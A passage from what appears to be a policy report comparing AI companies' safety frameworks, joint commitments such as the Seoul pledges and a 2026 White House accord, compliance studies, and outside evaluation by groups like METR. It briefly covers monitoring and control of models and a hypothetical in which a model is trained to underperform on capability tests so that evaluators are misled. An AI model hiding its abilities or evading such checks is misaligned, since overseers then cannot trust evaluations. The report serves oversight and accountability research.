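Anthropic made the testing interval, the standard for insiders and the entry-level research threshold easier to satisfy shortly before or after they caused difficulty. If it were only correcting mistakes as it learned, some of the rules it was about to break should have become stricter. Most of the changes that did make the framework stricter concerned disclosure and oversight, such as the Risk Reports, the Trust's powers and the duty to disclose redactions. Those can embarrass Anthropic, but they rarely stop it from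 training or releasing a model. One would expect this pattern from a company that wrote its framework sincerely but also has a business to run.

Not every change relaxed the rules. In version 2.1 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in the February rewrite it committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Nine versions from one company are also too few for a firm conclusion. An outside author might have relaxed some of the same rules, including the sixfold buffer, which nobody could have calculated.

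A better test would be to give different authors the same problem. METR, a developer's safety staff and a government institute could each write a threshold for Heron's help with biology and the safeguards that should apply once it is reached, using the same test results and without seeing each other's drafts. If the developer's version consistently allowed an earlier release, authorship would be a likely cause. The experiment would be cheap, and the developer could take part without committing to any of the drafts.

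Anthropic's next revision will also test whether a company weakens its own rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has now met the research threshold, so any change to the threshold's definition, or to the work it promised to do at that point, will affect the company immediately. Adding a burdensome safeguard that no rival has adopted would be good evidence against the suspicion that companies weaken their rules in this way.

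## How companies and governments drafted their joint commitments

Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to rewrite its framework. A joint commitment requires competitors to agree, so the least willing company has a lot of influence over the wording if the others want its signature. Governments usually help announce these commitments, but their role in writing them has varied widely. The Biden administration organised the White House commitments of July 2023, and Britain and South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord of September 2026.

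### The 2023 commitments and the British guidance

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection AI and Meta, announced eight voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July, and eight more companies joined in September. Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser, helped write the text, and the administration said it had consulted twenty other governments. How much of the wording came from the companies isn't public.

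The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, research the risks, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The eighth promise, to use AI on society's greatest problems, required little new effort because they were already advertising it.

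Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the commitments stated no penalty for breaking them. They also set no threshold at which a developer had to withhold a model, so Heron's developer could have tested the model, found that it helped novices make a pathogen, published that result and released Heron anyway without violating the commitments.

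The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* addressed that gap, though only as advice. It came out in October 2023, just before the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Officials had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the guidance was meant to give developers options to choose from and help everyone else understand those policies. Six of its nine processes came from the July commitments. The most important addition was "responsible capability scaling", which had the same if-then structure as the policy Anthropic had published a month earlier, including a readiness to pause.

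The guidance was stricter on two points than many company frameworks have been since. Thresholds would be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met them, and companies would back up their internal governance with external verification, such as independent audits. But officials didn't require any of this. They had worked on the document with companies, academics and civil society, and they wrote that developers would be "best placed to determine their applicability".

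### What survived in Seoul

Sixteen companies pledged to adopt part of this menu when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul the following May. The British and South Korean governments published the text as hosts, but it isn't public who wrote which parts.

The guidance had described "preparations to pause", but the signatories made a firmer promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments dropped the test of whether different observers would agree. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate, and so would control when the promise applied. The commitments weakened external verification even more. A company only had to explain how outsiders were involved in checking its work, if they were, so it also kept control of who would find out when the promise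 applied.

The signatories also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seven developers published their first frameworks that month, which suggests the deadline had some effect even though there was no penalty for missing it.

### From a state dinner to a White House lunch

The 2026 accord came after a stronger proposal stalled. In June President Trump ordered his officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House also considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order for it. That plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information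 that relied on unnamed sources. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first.

In the week that report appeared, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026) traced the accord to their conversation in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Semafor). They discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the major companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang helped persuade them.

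All of this comes from anonymous sources. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Gold had one source for the story and two more who confirmed it. Politico spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Some of Politico's sources may also have been Semafor's, so there may be fewer than eight independent sources. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

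The public statements are consistent with this account, but they don't settle who wrote the text. Johnson told reporters that the commitments were voluntary and that he had "urged this meeting for weeks" (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). If so, the idea of a meeting came before the dinner. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) attributes the meeting to OpenAI's decision to cancel a release over safety concerns, but that can't have been the whole reason, because the decision came only a day before the lunch. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (AP).

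If the anonymous account is right, the text went from a dinner conversation to the president's signature in less than a week. Other executives and some officials saw it before the signing, and the public saw it afterwards. By contrast, independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice over several rounds, with comments from companies and civil society.

Six executives signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies develop frontier models and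 had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

The accord's content fits the views of its reported author. Before the accord, Zuckerberg had rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Under the accord, each company has its own controls, auditor and board committee. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is closer to what Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted. Perhaps this was a concession to win their companies' support, but no one has published the earlier drafts that would show whether it was.

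### Four layers of control

The accord has four layers of controls and audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Heron's developer would monitor the model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. It would pay particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that Heron breaks into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors would receive reports from all three and make sure the company acted on them.

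The internal team, the auditor and the directors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose the company intends Heron's filters to block 90% of dangerous questions about biology, and they block 92%. All three can report success, even if the answers that get through are enough for a novice to make a pathogen.

The accord has no common technical standard that could settle whether 90% is enough. It also doesn't name an auditor, so the developer can choose a lenient one. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. When it was signed in September, the accord had no deadline, and National Law Review points out that it also has no penalty and no federal agency to supervise compliance.

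| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Biden administration | British and South Korean hosts | Zuckerberg, according to unnamed sources |
| Who held the draft | White House staff; the companies' share isn't public | Not public | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials, according to unnamed sources |
| Who else had a say | Companies and twenty governments | Companies; academics and civil society had contributed to the earlier guidance | Other executives, briefly |
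| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information | Publish thresholds and stop if risks exceed them | Monitor models, check the controls and report to the board |
| Who checks | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned | An auditor the company chooses and a committee of its board |
| Stated penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The accord requires an outside auditor and an independent board committee, which neither earlier pledge did. Its weakness is that it sets no limit on the models themselves. If Heron crossed a threshold its developer had set under the Seoul commitments and the safeguards failed, the developer would be committed under Seoul to holding the model back, but under the accord only to having people look into the problem. The Seoul commitments still apply to all six of the accord's signatories, since five signed in Seoul and Nvidia joined later.

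AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories gave up almost nothing. It says that the text is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, and that every leading developer already has a safety team, outside evaluators and some board oversight. The companies also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. If Congress did, the newsletter says, the signatories would have written the rules in advance, and smaller competitors would have to pay for arrangements the largest companies already have.

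That danger is real, but the argument overstates how much oversight already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic had only just begun to embed outside evaluators, and researchers who examined company frameworks in 2025 found little sign of independent oversight.

### Dates for the auditors

On the day of the signing, Trump talked about naming some ten people to a committee that would "watch over the whole enterprise". The closest thing to such a committee since then is the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Jay Clayton would lead it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump promised that the task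 force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but its leaders are all government officials and its main task is to coordinate federal policy.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force set up a working group on the accord under Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes Clayton as saying the government now had "a protocol and a path" for making sure companies implement the accord. He added that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

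On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and the White House published the first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

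The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to audit. The directors may meet on the day the standards are due, when an auditor would have little, if anything, to tell them about compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no deadline for completing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has reached a conclusion about its models.

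The wording may also have narrowed slightly. In September the companies could use an outside "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement mentions only an auditor they "hire". That may just be shorthand, but if officials mean it literally, METR would not fit the description well, because it accepts no funding from AI companies and has been reluctant to call its work auditing.

The task force may not last long enough to see the results. CNA reports that it was set up for 120 days, which would end in mid-February if counted from the October meeting. It also has to give Trump a report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a law would give officials information the accord doesn't entitle them to. Representative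 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the plan lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

The companies also promised in September to meet regularly on standards. The meeting of 3 December is the only one publicly reported so far, and officials attended to ask about deadlines. It produced dates for each company's internal standards, but no common one.

### The Frontier Model Forum and a possible successor

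The companies already had an organization for writing common standards. In July 2023 they had promised the White House they would create or join a forum to develop shared standards and best practices. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later.

The Forum publishes guidance on details that joint pledges leave out. The Seoul commitments would require Heron's developer to set thresholds, but its biologists also need to know what kind of threshold to write and how to test the model against it. In November 2024, three months before the Seoul deadline, the Forum published a paper on what a safety framework should contain. It has since published papers on thresholds, capability tests and outside assessments. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

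This work is useful, and governments would struggle to do it alone because much of the relevant experience is inside the companies. But the members pay for the Forum and sit on its board, and a member that ignores a paper faces no penalty. The Forum can more easily describe practices its members already share than settle disputes between them, and it has left open the choice between a fixed baseline and marginal risk.

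Many companies that the Forum's standards would affect also don't belong to it. Its six members make up half of the twelve developers with safety frameworks, and fewer than a third of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Mistral and all the Chinese developers are not members.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working together on standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July, Hassabis had proposed a body backed by the US government and compared it to the one that oversees American brokers. But The Information's sources say the companies are going ahead without government oversight.

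| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | Yes | No |

李 describes a plan in which SAFA would accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. This would fill several of the accord's gaps. If auditors were accredited and applied a common standard, Heron's developer couldn't pass an audit by setting itself easy targets and hiring someone lenient.

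SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models don't expect to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They might then have to follow rules that three competitors had written, so some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern.

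### What a government's signature adds

Since September, the government has contributed to the accord mainly by following up on it. The companies signed a promise with no dates, and 65 days later they gave dates to officials. They could have set deadlines on their own, but a company that misses one now has to explain itself to a task force that includes the FTC chairman, which is more uncomfortable than explaining itself to a competitor.

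There is less evidence that the government improved the text. Two of Politico's sources said officials helped to shape it, but didn't say what they changed. Unlike the accord, the 2023 and 2024 texts both contained promises to publish safety information, and governments seem to have had a larger part in them. Three cases are too few to show that the choice of author caused the difference. Trump opposed stricter rules, so his own staff might have written something just as light.

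The president's signature on the accord doesn't give companies much legal protection for working together either. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, and Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices. The companies argued that federal officials had encouraged the scheme, but the court rejected that defence because Congress hadn't authorised it. For the same reason, the president's signature wouldn't make an agreement to pause lawful.

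A government's signature can also make an industry text look like a substitute for public policy. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks declared the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president, while Amodei called the accord only a start. How much this matters depends on what the government would otherwise have done. The executive order had stalled before the accord, and Johnson said Congress had found consensus "elusive", so the accord probably didn't displace an imminent rule. It may still have made it easier to leave the order stalled.

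Other governments have since backed a more demanding text. Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce this pledge either.

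The American government has power over the companies that signed its accord, so its signature could matter more than Canada's or France's if it is willing to use that power. If one of the six companies hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, the task force will have to decide whether to tell the public.

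## Whether companies do what they promised

OpenAI and Meta will each keep a promise they made under the White House accord if they hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but that promise is not very demanding. A company can also break a demanding promise while being at least as careful as its competitors. For example, if Heron's developer promised to monitor every internal use of its models, a rival promised only "appropriate" monitoring, and each monitors 90% of uses, only Heron's developer has broken its promise.

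Judging a company fairly requires looking at both the wording of its promises and its conduct. Researchers know much more about the wording, because anyone can read a published framework.

### How demanding the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and banking. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% if it gave a few details, 50% if it gave decent information with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

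The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that, for each criterion, copied the best provision any of the twelve had written.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
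| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard from industries with decades of practice, and no AI company had promised to meet it. The 54% is a fairer target, since at least one company has already published each of the provisions behind it.

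Google DeepMind scored 13% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. The score is a weighted average of three parts. Publishing the risk models counts for 40%, and Google DeepMind got 25% for that. The method for building them counts for another 40%, and the company got 8.5%. Review of the models by independent experts counts for the last 20%, and Google DeepMind got zero, as did Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere.

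(0.4 × 25) + (0.4 × 8.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 13.4

A gap of a point or two between companies in this ranking means very little. Expert review, for example, makes up 20% of the risk-modelling score, which is 40% of the risk-identification score, which is a quarter of the total. That makes it worth only 2% of the total. The best mark any company got for expert review was 50%. If Google DeepMind had matched that, its total would have risen from 20% to 21%, the same as Meta's.

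Even the 50% was generous for Anthropic. The company had written that it expected its security audits to include independent validation of threat modelling, but it hadn't promised the same for its main risks, such as biological weapons.

Companies scored worst on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, where nine of the twelve got zero and the other three got no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for instance, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since said more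 about this outside their frameworks.

The scores apply to the 2025 versions of the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. They graded the August 2025 version of xAI's policy, which xAI has also revised. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were also among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

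Anthropic's rewrite is a useful test of the scoring system. The old promise to pause was worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had half marks for it, or about 1.6 points. Losing them all would lower its score from 34% to about 32%. It could regain 1.4 points by setting up a management risk committee like G42's. Many critics of the rewrite would think the committee a terrible substitute for the promise, so they have reason to be careful about relying on the total.

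### The White House promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the fifteen companies that made the eight White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it.

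Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each. They used only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had only five months to meet its commitments, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

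| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

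The study gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The average is 23% if Palantir gets full marks and 17% if it gets none. The score for labelling is inflated because half the companies didn't make audio or image models and passed automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A "no" in this study means the researchers couldn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. A company with excellent protection for its model weights may say little about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company published enough to earn a "yes" on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

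Public reporting is the exception, because companies promised to publish. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five of the sixteen published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. This is the study's best evidence that companies broke promises, but it isn't conclusive, because the July 2023 promises exempted less powerful models, and some companies' main models may have been exempt.

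A "yes" also doesn't necessarily mean that a company fully kept its promise. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with the charity Thorn, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, since the White House text didn't specify how much was enough. They also couldn't tell whether a company changed its behaviour because of the promise or would have done the same anyway.

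Some companies had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The software company Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but it got no credit because it hadn't said that they covered its AI systems.

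In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection AI replied. It found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. Wang and colleagues say their own results largely agree. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, though the companies supplied the evidence in both cases.

### The Seoul deadline

Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, a promise that is much easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

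By the end of February, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one, six of them that month. IBM and Samsung had other kinds of documents, and the other four, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had none.

The four companies that joined later had less time. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added them on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but METR lists none for the other two.

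Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a pledge without penalties, but that count includes any framework, however weak or incomplete. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project announced that most of the sixteen had failed to meet every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, though Meta and xAI had both published something by then. xAI's document was only a draft, which the company didn't finish until August.

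xAI then provided one of the clearest examples of a company ignoring its own text. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025, as Stelling and colleagues report, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out. xAI could argue that a draft didn't bind it. But in that case it had no framework in force until six months after the deadline.

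Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. This failure is easy to establish because the promise had a date and anyone could see whether a company had met it.

### The index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's summer index was still the newest edition on the institute's home page in early December. For this edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.

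The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers.

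A company can weaken or withdraw a promise without breaking it. Heron's developer would break a promise to pause if it kept working after its model crossed the line. If it had deleted the promise a month earlier, it would have broken no promise, but the model would be just as dangerous to the public. A tracker that counts only broken promises would miss this, which is a good reason to record withdrawn ones as well.

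The framework grades don't reliably show which companies kept the Seoul promise. Mistral and Z.ai both signed in Seoul and neither published a framework, yet Mistral got an F and Z.ai a D−. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed and have no frameworks either, got a D− and an F respectively. The institute says its ratings of the Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulations, which may be a sensible basis for judging how safe a company is likely to be.

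Mistral objected to being ranked last. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, it said the method didn't suit its approach. Anyone can download Mistral's models and modify them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral also said that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

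Mistral has a point about some indicators, since a developer can't run filters on a copy that somebody else controls. But a developer of open models can still publish a framework and explain in it, for example, which test results would stop it from releasing a model that nobody can withdraw later. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and it didn't explain in its reply why it hasn't.

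Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer it either. Tegmark also said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and he took the five completed responses as a sign that companies care. They may care mainly about their grades, but that could still lead them to improve.

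### Vague promises, private conduct and the graders

Companies with stronger frameworks also tended to do better on the White House promises.

| Company | Framework text, 2025 | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
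| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This doesn't show that companies that promise more also deliver more, because both studies give higher scores to companies that publish a lot. A company that did so would do well in both even if it were careless in private. Eight companies are also too few to establish a link, and the promises in the two columns aren't the same.

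One might even expect the opposite result, because vague promises are easier to keep. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. In the next version, from September 2025, it dropped the example and compared the pace with "historical rates" instead. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores for changes like these, which also make it harder to tell when either company has broken a promise.

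The two companies may have had good reasons for their revisions, and their practices may not have changed. Stelling and colleagues say that without a public explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision reflects learning or a weaker commitment. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which the company explained at length.

A precise rule, however, gives a company more opportunities to fail. Anthropic received the study's only perfect score, for specifying how often it would test its models, both by the calendar and by growth in computing power. It had disclosed in 2024 that it missed an earlier version of that deadline by three days. Few people would have known about the delay if the company had promised only to test "regularly".

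Smaller companies may find it easier to write impressive promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in AI capability. Perhaps the leaders could learn from those companies. The researchers also suggest that a company with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what it writes. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold does not restrict a company until one of its models gets near that threshold.

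Private conduct is harder to measure. A company with careful staff can score below a careless one if it publishes less detail. On security measures, Amazon got 74% for nearly three pages that named its encryption standards, while xAI got zero for a statement that it had "appropriate" standards. Amazon's text is better, but nobody could tell from it whether Amazon's model weights are harder to steal. That would take a security test.

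Some of the graders have potential conflicts of interest. Three of the six researchers on the SaferAI study also helped write the scheme that supplied its criteria. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published a reason for each of their 780 marks, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. Wang and colleagues also published a reason for each of their 480 answers. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, had funding from a Stanford fellowship and was separately involved in the EU's code of practice.

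The Future of Life Institute is more openly partisan. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. The reviewers are distinguished researchers and advocates who volunteered, and they may well be right about the danger. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one or two severe reviewers lowered a company's grade.

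Different standards produce different rankings even when nobody is biased. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only what the frameworks promised, whereas other assessments also include safety research and reports on particular models. Anyone who quotes one of these scores should also say what it measures.

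### Evidence of a kept promise

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each part and whether the commitment led them to change anything. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its voluntary commitments to its actions. Such pages are helpful, but a company can choose to list only its successes.

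Suppose Heron's developer wants to prove that it monitors every internal use of the model. It would first need a complete list of those uses, preferably from the records of its computing system, because the monitoring team's records would leave out anything the team had missed. An outside auditor could then choose some uses at random and look for their monitoring logs. If the developer had failed to monitor 10% of uses, the chance that 30 random checks would all find logs is about 4% (0.9³⁰). If it had failed to monitor 1%, the auditor would need about 300 checks to be similarly confident of finding an unmonitored use.

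The auditor should also compare the logs with what the developer did before it made the promise. If the developer was already monitoring everything, it has kept the promise, but the promise hasn't made Heron any safer.

A promise about dangerous thresholds needs different evidence, because the threshold may not matter for years. The developer would have to save its test results and the exact wording of the rule on the day it made each release decision, so that it couldn't change either later. It should also publish a list of exceptions, including rules it dropped shortly before they would have applied.

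The most convincing evidence would be a case in which following the rule hurt the company, such as by delaying a release or losing a customer, and records from the time showed that managers had wanted to go ahead. If Heron's developer has no such case after several years, its models may never have come near the threshold, or its staff may have found a way around the rule each time. The saved test results would help an auditor work out which happened.

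## What outside reviewers were allowed to see and what they found

The first outside evaluators could give a model tasks but learned little about what its developer already knew. By 2026, METR was reading confidential drafts of Anthropic's argument that a model was safe enough, questioning the staff behind them, and publishing its disagreements.

### From testing a model to checking an argument

METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. OpenAI gave it several early versions but not the final one, which was better at solving problems. METR also couldn't fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. In 2024 METR said there had been no formal expectation that its findings would inform the release, and that it had neither the right nor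 the responsibility to report them outside the company. OpenAI could therefore have released the model despite an alarming finding, and the public might never have known.

A developer may also know something that makes an outsider's tests misleading. If Heron's developer had trained the model to do badly on the kind of biology task that evaluators use, an evaluator who didn't know this would wrongly conclude from the low score that Heron knew little biology.

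When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an "assurance checklist" that asked the company to confirm or deny assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reprints a similar checklist. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it hadn't quietly trained away a dangerous ability and that it knew of no special reason to distrust the test results. If a company lies in its answers, its staff or a later investigator could expose the specific lie. That risk discourages lying, but METR can't tell from an answer alone whether it is true.

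### How much access is enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. They considered access to the model, information about it and time separately, since a company can give evaluators a lot of one and little of another. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

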